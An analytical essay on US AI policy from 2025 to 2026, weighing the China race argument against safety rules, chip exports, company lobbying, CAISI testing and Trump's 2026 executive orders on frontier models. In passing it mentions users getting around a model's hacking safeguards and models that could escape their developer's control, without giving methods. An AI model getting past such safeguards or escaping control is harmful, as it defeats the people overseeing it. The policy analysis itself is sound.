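*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins with the idea that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". On the same theory, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the full "stack", meaning the chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications needed to use AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025).

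The argument is roughly that when a country fills its data centres with American chips, its programmers write software for those chips, which makes switching suppliers expensive. American companies spend their profits on designing better chips, while Huawei loses the customers and income it would need to catch up. The United States then influences the technical standards that everyone follows, and can threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. If all this is right, the diffusion rule would have damaged America's position by sending customers to Chinese suppliers. Huang applied the same reasoning to sales in China itself, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States.

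An official could coherently hold this position, sincerely wanting to beat China while opposing safety rules and supporting chip sales. David Sacks may be an example. He had disliked the diffusion rule and questioned the Washington consensus that selling AI chips abroad was bad for the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

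But the theory is a much better argument for selling to friendly countries than for selling to China. Trump's export order was about "allies and partners", and required the packages to comply with export controls. A Saudi company that buys Nvidia chips may well run American models on them, but a Chinese developer will use them to train Chinese models that compete with American ones around the world. So sales to China may strengthen America's position in chips while weakening its position in models.

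The theory also assumes that China will stay dependent if the United States lets it. Alexander called this historically naive, since China has repeatedly acquired foreign technology and then learned to make its own. Its government can order companies to develop Chinese chips even when better foreign ones are for sale. Events since then mostly support him. After Trump's officials approved the H20, China raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By the time the first H200s arrived, James thought it was already too late for Nvidia, because Chinese suppliers had taken over the market. (This also makes the sales look less dangerous, because China can hardly gain much from chips it doesn't buy.)

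Alexander's other objection was that chips are scarce. Every one that Nvidia sells to China is one that an American company cannot use.

Even if the theory is right, it gives little reason to abandon safety rules. Biden's officials also wanted the world to use American AI, and they pursued that goal while running the AI Safety Institute. Foreign customers might prefer models that a government has tested. An official who accepted the theory would have reason to deregulate only if they also believed that safety rules make American products noticeably worse, slower or more expensive.

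The desire to spread American technology can explain why Trump dropped the diffusion rule. Revenue and trade bargaining are simpler explanations for the chip sales to China, since the government took a share of the money and made some of its concessions during negotiations with Beijing. Trump's chip policy also went from strict in April 2025 to permissive by August, while his policy on safety rules stayed much the same. If fear of Chinese AI had driven both policies, they should have moved together. Some officials probably did have that fear, and the H20 ban suggests they prevailed for a while. But it did not stop the White House from allowing chip sales to China, which makes it less convincing as the main reason for getting rid of safety rules.

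### Comparing safety rules with chip sales

Alexander, who sympathises with the AI safety movement, tried to estimate how much each policy would matter. He wrote before Trump approved the H200 and while officials were discussing sales of a better chip.

Alexander started from an estimate that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the cost of the safety laws that American politicians were considering at the time. These would mainly make the largest developers publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already did similar tests, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a large company, or 0.1 per cent of the minimum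 $25 billion cost of training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the true figure to about 1 per cent, and he added another 1 per cent for the rules that advocates might ask for next.

For chips, he used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add about 30 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If the US government also allowed large-scale chip sales to China, it would fall to about 1.7.

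Alexander left most of these figures as ratios, but they are easy to convert into time. Suppose that every tenfold advantage in computing power is worth 18 months, the middle of his range. A hundredfold advantage is then worth 36 months, and in general:

months of lead = 18 × log₁₀(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

A rule that adds 2 per cent to the cost of training has the same effect as dividing American computing power by 1.02, which shortens the American lead by 18 × log₁₀(1.02), or 0.15 months. Chip sales that reduce a 30-fold advantage in computing power to 1.7-fold shorten the lead by 18 × log₁₀(30 ÷ 1.7), or 22 months.

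| Change | American advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10 to 9.8 | 5 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 10 to 9.1 | 23 days |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 31 to 10 | 9 months |
| Large-scale chip sales | 30 to 1.7 | 22 months |

On these assumptions the chip sales do about 145 times as much damage as the 2 per cent rule. That ratio doesn't depend on how many months a tenfold advantage is worth, because the number multiplies both results. Eighteen months is a reasonable guess, because if training costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with a tenth of the computing power needs about 20 months to catch up. But CAISI's finding in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only eight months behind suggests that the real lead may be smaller. If a tenfold advantage is worth eight months, the loss is 2 days from the 2 per cent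 rule and 10 months from the chip sales.

The figure for chip sales is probably too high as an estimate of what Trump did. It is based on the computing power added in a single year rather than each country's total, and on large sales of what Alexander called the most "price-performant" chip on the market. Trump instead approved the H200, and few reached China before August 2026. The comparison is better evidence of which policy someone who feared China should have worried about than of how much of its lead the United States has lost.

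In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected his conclusion. His main objection was that the direct cost of a rule is a poor measure of how much it slows a company down. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in its legal department, but he thought they slowed the company's work by far more than that. He thought safety rules could similarly delay decisions, make researchers cautious, and deter talented young engineers who dislike compliance work.

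Krishnan also doubted Alexander's view that China would be content to follow closely behind and concentrate on applying AI in factories, drones and robots. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence, and China's government can redirect enormous sums when its priorities change. Krishnan thought every month would matter if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and the race is close, but that even a six-month delay for safety work might be fine if progress is gradual and the United States keeps its advantage in chips.

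Krishnan's point about friction is good, and 2 per cent could easily be too low. A rule that delayed every American model by a month would do as much harm as one that raised training costs by 14 per cent. But even a six-month delay would be only about a quarter of the time lost through chip sales in Alexander's scenario. Krishnan did not dispute that part of the comparison. He thought restricting chip sales to China was "probably good", even though it helped Huawei, and he agreed that critics of AI safety sometimes argued in bad faith.

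His picture of a close race doesn't justify those critics' position either, because someone who believes that every month matters should object to the chip sales even more strongly than to the safety rules. Alexander suspected that many people who objected more to the safety rules had never seriously compared the two. He thought they had a story to tell about government and excessive caution, and that the AI safety movement made "a convenient villain".

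Both writers considered a more charitable explanation. Regulation tends to grow, so an opponent might fight a light rule now to prevent a more burdensome one later. Such an opponent would be reacting less to Biden's modest reporting requirement than to what safety advocates seemed likely to demand next, and some advocates had already asked for a pause. The advocates' own words would then be part of the cause, even if the opponent talked mainly about China.

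## How the China argument fared in Congress and federal policy, March to December 2025

While Trump's officials were deciding which chips China could buy, they were also writing the AI Action Plan he had ordered in January. They invited comments until 15 March 2025, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. According to Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, the biggest AI companies all had strong views about the plan but wanted different things.

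### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI (2025) mentioned China more than 30 times in a 15-page submission, by Transformer's count, and connected it to all five of its proposals:

| What OpenAI wanted | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | China benefits if American companies have to obey burdensome state laws |
| Easier chip exports to friendly countries, strict controls on China | The world should build on American AI, not Chinese AI |
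| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same material whatever the law says |
| Government help with data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Faster use of AI by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its own government and armed forces |

OpenAI would have wanted most of these things anyway. A company that trains its models on books and news articles gains from permissive copyright law whatever China does. Yet OpenAI used some of its strongest language on copyright, predicting that if Chinese developers alone have unrestricted access to data, "the race for AI is effectively over".

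The request about state laws bears most directly on safety. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from some of the resulting laws if they voluntarily cooperated with federal testing. It mentioned state rules on "frontier model security" and cited California's SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom had vetoed, as an example. OpenAI was therefore citing Chinese competition to avoid rules meant to prevent catastrophes. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begged for AI regulation many times.

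OpenAI's reason was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The argument has some merit, since California would struggle to fine a developer in Hangzhou that gives its models away. But OpenAI did not estimate how much the laws would delay American companies. It thought DeepSeek's R1 was at best as good as several American models, and treated it as a sign that the American lead was narrowing.

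Google also asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, but its *Response* (2025) to the government's request for comments mentions China only in a passage on patents. Google argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow development, and it complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It did describe a "global AI competition", but its case against state laws didn't depend on the competitor being China.

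Anthropic (2025) shared OpenAI's fear of China and used it to ask for more government involvement in safety. It supported the goal of American "dominance" and expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that the government should therefore be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for dangerous abilities. It asked officials to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it access to classified computing facilities.

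R1 was one of Anthropic's main examples. Its researchers had found that the model answered most of their questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intentions were plainly malicious. They did not think R1 itself had enough knowledge to be a security threat, but they worried that a later model, released just as freely, might. Anthropic also reported that its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It said that if evidence showed AI posed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers like Anthropic to test for them.

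Anthropic also asked for tighter chip controls and better protection against the theft of model weights. It argued that anyone who stole a single frontier model would get the benefit of all the computing power that the export controls were supposed to deny China. These measures would also have hurt Anthropic's competitors, so the company was as self-interested as OpenAI.

The three submissions show that the rivalry with China did not by itself determine what a company asked for. OpenAI used it to argue against state safety laws, Anthropic used it to argue for testing, and Google opposed the state laws with little reference to it. All three wanted the government to keep evaluating frontier models. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single point of contact for companies, and Google wanted voluntary tests for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. The industry's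 lobbying can help explain the hostility to binding rules, but not any wish to abolish the institute.

### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had announced that the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could "secure U.S. dominance" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025)).

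In his previous testimony to Congress, in May 2023, Altman mentioned safety dozens of times and proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those that could pose significant risks. In 2025 he hardly mentioned safety, according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025). He said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). When a senator asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes.

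He still said there would have to be some guardrails, agreed that rules should depend on the level of risk, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he had rejected the central idea of his earlier licensing proposal, that companies must get permission in advance.

Competition with China does not easily explain this change. Altman had warned intelligence officials about Chinese AI in 2017 and still asked for a licensing agency in 2023. In December 2024, before R1, he was already telling Fox Business that America had "got to lead" in AI, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. His company and his audience had clearly changed. By the summer of 2024, Goldman writes, half of the OpenAI employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. The senators in charge of the committee wanted to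 hear about winning, and Altman may have adapted to that. R1 could have strengthened his feeling that OpenAI had no time to lose, since he told Cruz that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time".

Cruz made the fullest case for deregulation at the hearing. He said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", but almost all his evidence about the effects of regulation came from Europe. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one was now more than 50 per cent larger. He attributed nearly all of the difference to technology and the shale boom, though shale gas has little to do with how a country regulates software. He accused Biden of copying Europe's failed policies with an order that "cast AI as dangerous and opaque".

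Cruz cited competition with China to show what was at stake and Europe as evidence that regulation holds back technology, but that evidence is open to question. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* discusses the work of Anu Bradford, a law professor who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. She accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small companies, but thinks these causes matter far more.

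Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was just as keen to beat China, but she wanted NIST to set standards because common standards had helped the internet grow quickly. She reminded Cruz that the committee had passed seven technology bills the previous year, including one on NIST standards, and that these had then stalled. By May 2025 both parties wanted to beat China, so that aim no longer distinguished supporters of AI rules from opponents.

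### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Cruz told the hearing that in 1998 Congress had stopped the states from taxing the internet for ten years, so that a confusing mix of local laws would not stifle online commerce. House Republicans soon proposed something similar for AI. A clause in their budget bill would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law that regulated AI models, other AI systems or "automated decision systems".

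The clause covered automated decision systems as well as frontier models. Those systems can include software that sorts job applications or sets insurance prices, so the clause threatened consumer protection and anti-discrimination rules as well as laws against catastrophic risks. It would have applied even if Congress passed no national rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, called it "completely insane". He contrasted it with a law that would override the states while creating a federal system for regulating AI models, and he doubted that a budget bill could lawfully contain it.

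Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, made a similar argument against state regulation in 2025. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", Transformer reports.

The House passed the bill, including the ban, on 22 May 2025, but the ban never became law. This is the best available test of how much the China argument could achieve in Congress. Republicans controlled both chambers, the largest AI companies wanted relief from state laws, and R1 was only four months old. These were good conditions for fear of China to remove safety rules, if it was strong enough to do so regardless of opposition.

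The House voted on an entire budget, so the result doesn't show that a majority of members would have supported the ban by itself. A member of Congress could also accept the China argument and still oppose the ban, either because it overrode the states or because it put nothing in place of their laws. At the May hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Altman he did not want to overregulate AI, but "we can't repeat the mistakes of the internet and social media era", when children had been harmed. A senator with that worry had reason to leave state laws alone until there was a federal one.

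The China argument is most persuasive against rules for a few large developers at the frontier. It is much less persuasive against rules that protect children from chatbots, because it is hard to see how those rules would help China. Because the ban covered every kind of AI rule, its supporters had to defend it in areas where their best argument hardly applied. A narrower ban, limited to safety rules for frontier models, might have done better.

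The industry kept using the China argument. In August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

Less than two weeks after the House vote, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Censorship was a favourite grievance of Trump's coalition, and Vance had raised it in Paris. The grievance has no obvious connection with Chinese competition, so this part of Lutnick's statement supports the coalition explanation of the turn better than the China one.

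Competition with China may have helped the institute survive. OpenAI had proposed that a reimagined institute compare American AI with that of rivals and check foreign models for hidden back doors. Anthropic had used R1 to argue that the government needed to be able to test whatever appeared on the internet. The administration disliked the word "safety" but could still see the use of an institute that examined Chinese models. By September, CAISI had published its unflattering report on DeepSeek.

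The renamed institute looked fairly similar to what OpenAI had asked for in March, a voluntary partnership run by the Commerce Department. This may reflect OpenAI's influence, but Google and Anthropic had also asked for the testing to continue, and the simplest way to continue it was to keep the people already doing it.

### The Action Plan's race and its safety work

The Trump administration published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its first line states that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In the introduction, the president's advisers Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio call the plan "our roadmap to victory". Trump's replacement order in January had mentioned dominance but not a race or a rival, so the competitiveness framing had become more explicit in six months. R1 could have had this kind of effect, although the same language had already appeared in the companies'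 submissions and at the hearing in May.

The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government. It also called for discouraging state regulation, which revived the aim of the failed ban by milder means.

Yet officials kept a good deal of safety work in the plan, including the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) and measures against the misuse of AI in biology. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have long asked for interpretability research, because a developer who cannot tell why a model behaves well has little assurance that it will keep doing so.

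*Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's stronger safety testing and said that many of its recommendations reflected Anthropic's own submission. Companies often claim this kind of influence, and other respondents had asked for some of the same things. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and a binding requirement for developers to be open about their work.

The AI Action Plan opposed binding rules on companies but supported funding for safety research and voluntary testing. The White House evidently did not believe that every safety measure helped China. This fits the lobbying explanation well, because OpenAI and Google had made almost exactly the same distinction. It fits the simple version of the China explanation less well, because a government that thought safety work itself put the US at a disadvantage would have cut the research too.

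In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A president can tell federal agencies how to treat the states, but he cannot repeal state laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". Some states had meanwhile passed AI safety laws.

The order continued a pattern that goes back to SB 1047. California's legislators passed that bill despite the warning about China, but the governor vetoed it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his own, but he needed Congress to ban state AI laws. When Congress did not agree, he turned to another order. These few cases, each of which had other causes too, suggest that opponents of AI rules succeeded more easily when they had to persuade one sympathetic executive rather than a legislature. If so, the 2025 turn owed a lot to who was president.

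### Would giving up rules help America win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the China argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has secured an unbeatable lead. He argues that this belief makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

Abiri thinks a lead gained by deregulating would not last, because AI spreads too quickly. Developers learn from published research and open models, experienced staff change employers, and the cost of matching an older model keeps falling. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment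 in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

Some of his figures make the convergence look greater than it was. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but scores on any test converge once the best models are near the maximum. CAISI's later estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind is probably a better guide, though eight months is still a short time to benefit from having no rules.

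In reply to the claim that rules slow companies down enough to matter, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed them up. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got approval for sale 40 per cent faster than usual. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is as fast as no regulation, which is the comparison an opponent of AI rules would make. Abiri also mentions that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months, as evidence that China is no "wild west". This does weaken the claim that only American companies carry the burden of rules. But six months is nearly as long as the lead that CAISI measured, so the example also shows that a heavy-handed rule, unlike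 the reporting duty in Biden's order, can set a country back badly in a close race.

Abiri thinks that developing AI first without safeguards probably makes a country less safe. If rivals can copy a dangerous ability within months, the country that rushed to develop it has mostly helped its enemies get it sooner. He expects the damage to come first from cyberattacks and misinformation, then from biological weapons, and finally from systems that nobody can control. How convincing this is depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will be, which safety advocates and their critics were already arguing about.

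Abiri is less reliable on the companies' motives. To show that they all wanted regulatory relief, he quotes Anthropic asking the government to eliminate barriers to "rapid AI deployment". The sentence in Anthropic's submission continues "at the federal agencies", so the company was asking for changes that would make it easier for the government to buy and use AI, not for fewer rules on developers.

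His analysis is strongest on the second assumption, because the whole domestic debate depends on it. Even a lasting and valuable lead would not justify dropping a rule that caused a delay of only a few days. Neither OpenAI's submission nor Cruz's opening speech included an estimate of the delay an actual safety rule would cause. These weaknesses are not evidence that officials disbelieved the argument, since bad arguments can still persuade people.

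### Is the race a "dangerous fiction"?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised the organisers of the Paris summit, went further in a May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fiction, in his view, is that the US and China are racing towards a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead from which the loser could never recover. He writes that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction", and he thinks the story is dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling.

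Transformer's article, based on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives evidence that China's government has priorities other than building AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Its latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one national project, as a serious state attempt to build AGI would require. China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries eventually used, rather than to a weapon that only one side has.

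Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, gave an example of how talk of a race with China might be self-fulfilling. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said that its opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The best counterargument is that competition with China could matter even if China is not pursuing AGI. Electricity and the steam engine changed which countries were rich and which had the strongest armies. Cruz told the Senate that the country leading in AI would "shape the 21st-century global order", and said in an interview afterwards that losing to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). In April 2025 Xi Jinping told China's senior leaders that AI was a strategic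 technology and urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government that treats AI like electricity today could also decide to pursue AGI after one impressive demonstration, and American officials would be rash to assume that it won't.

This is persuasive up to a point, and it makes "fiction" too strong a word for the rivalry as a whole. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower point still holds, because a long contest over chips, exports and factories has no end point at which the loser is ruined. Delaying a few months for testing therefore matters much less. The claim that America cannot accept any delay depends on the more extreme version of the race, which some of Trump's own advisers rejected. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that AGI would arrive soon harmful and "now effectively proven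 wrong".

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take the extreme version of the China argument seriously and still argue against racing. They ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run. If both start level and can agree to call the race off, they should.

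Their reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Suppose winning is worth W, losing costs L, and calling off the race leaves everyone where they were. Someone with a probability p of winning should race only if

p × W > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (W + L)

If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, racing makes sense only with a better than 80 per cent chance of winning. A country confident of a long lead might have that chance, but not one that has just discovered its rival is level. On this view, anyone who believed that R1 had erased America's lead should have become more interested in an agreement with China and less interested in going faster.

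Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a bigger AI lead may bring disproportionately bigger rewards, because advanced AI could speed up further progress. They reply that this gives a country already well ahead a reason to race. When two countries are level, each can cancel out the other's extra effort, so neither gains much.

It is harder to make calling off the race a real option. Each government would need to know that the other had stopped, and secret cheating is more tempting when the two countries are level, because a small advantage could decide the outcome. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory run jointly by the United States and China, with checks modelled on those in New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. They concede that the treaty's checks have broken down since Russia invaded Ukraine.

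## 2026: safety testing returns while competition with China continues

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration favoured voluntary testing of AI models and opposed almost any binding rule on the companies that made them. By May, the White House was drafting plans to examine powerful models before their release, mainly because of what one new American model could do. Administration officials still wanted to beat China, and Chinese developers were still close behind, which suggests that the rivalry alone did not determine American policy on safety.

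### Mythos and the first federal response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. Anthropic said Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The company didn't release the model to the public but gave it to selected partners so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

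Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. The White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic wanted to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Pentagon had recently blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some officials were now phasing out Anthropic's models while others helped agencies get Mythos.

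Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, but officials did not have to rely on the company's claims. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos.

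On 5 May CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which let it measure capabilities that safeguards can hide. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the AI Action Plan. The agreements therefore extended work that had survived the 2025 turn, so Mythos does not fully explain them.

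The administration was divided even over publicity. Days after the announcement, CAISI's staff received an order to take the page down, without explanation (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)).

### Who wanted what

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went furthest in public, telling Fox Business on 6 May that future models might have to go through a process before release, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The FDA, the American drug regulator, can keep a medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Hassett later said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

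Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026) that Bessent worried about banks and critical infrastructure, and complained privately that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing.

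Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth belonged to a group of "AI hawks" who feared that others would misuse such models. A White House official told TechCentral.ie that they wanted to do everything possible to stop the technology "ending up in China".

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still advised him from outside. He told Fox Business that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He concluded that the government should strengthen its own computer systems.

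Sacks was right that reviewing American models does nothing to restrain Chinese ones. But if China will soon have a similar tool, American defenders need the best American model early so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Early access for the government and selected companies helps them do that. Hegseth's group and Sacks agreed that China was the danger but chose different policies, so fear of China alone cannot explain either choice.

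### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May with the heads of leading AI companies present. It would have set up a voluntary system in which developers gave national security agencies access to new models for up to 90 days. He called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way.

Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). This is the clearest case in which the China argument appears to have stopped a safety measure at the last moment.

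Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump in the preceding day. One person familiar with the discussions gave a simpler reason for the decision, saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. The remark gives some support to the overreach explanation, because the speaker faulted the order for its supposed supporters even though it had little in common with a pause.

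Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting could become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. He also feared that vetting would slow American companies and let China take the lead, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump may have been repeating what Sacks had told him that morning. The China argument and the lobbying are as hard to separate here as in Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay.

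Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary system. Musk and Zuckerberg, who were both developing rival models, lobbied against it, though Musk's company xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests just two weeks earlier. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reports that, according to some people who spoke to Nextgov, several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. That might explain why the signing was postponed, but not why the text then changed.

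### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order with the review period cut from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text also gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role.

Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. Trump told agencies to protect federal networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists, and set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The part on new models, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from Biden's order in several ways:

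| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or less for some biological models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability, as judged by the NSA's director |
| What does the government get? | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
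| Do developers need permission to release a model? | No | No |

Trump's order explicitly rules out using its section on new models to create a licensing requirement. In other respects it is more ambitious than Biden's, since officials can learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's report. It also measures what a model can do, while Biden's threshold used computing power as a rough substitute. But Trump's test covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon, or at escaping its developer's control, would not qualify on those grounds.

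Just Security pointed out that the 30 days come before release to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Many news reports had mistakenly described them as a wait before public release. The trusted partners might then have the model to themselves for an indefinite time, so a company that cooperates could wait much longer than a month to sell its product widely.

A 90-day delay in releasing a model would not necessarily have taken three months off the eight-month lead that CAISI had just measured, because research can continue during the delay. While officials test one model, its developer can train the next, and can usually use the finished model to help. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that under the original window, a company that took part would ship later than one that did not, but they still thought the security benefits were worth it. They described the voluntary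 approach as the "ceiling" of Trump's policy on frontier models, meaning that officials would not go beyond it.

### How voluntary was the new system?

Ten days after the signing, the administration went well beyond that limit. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its technology with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Amazon then warned officials that users could get around the safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5.

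The restriction covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. It said the trick had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. Specialists doubted the restriction was legal, because customers generally use an AI model over the internet without anyone exporting it.

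Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the restriction partly by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models. Three weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a voluntary measure because it might cause America to lose its lead over China. Lutnick's restriction took two leading American models off the market, something no official had done under Biden's order, which had been criticized as burdensome.

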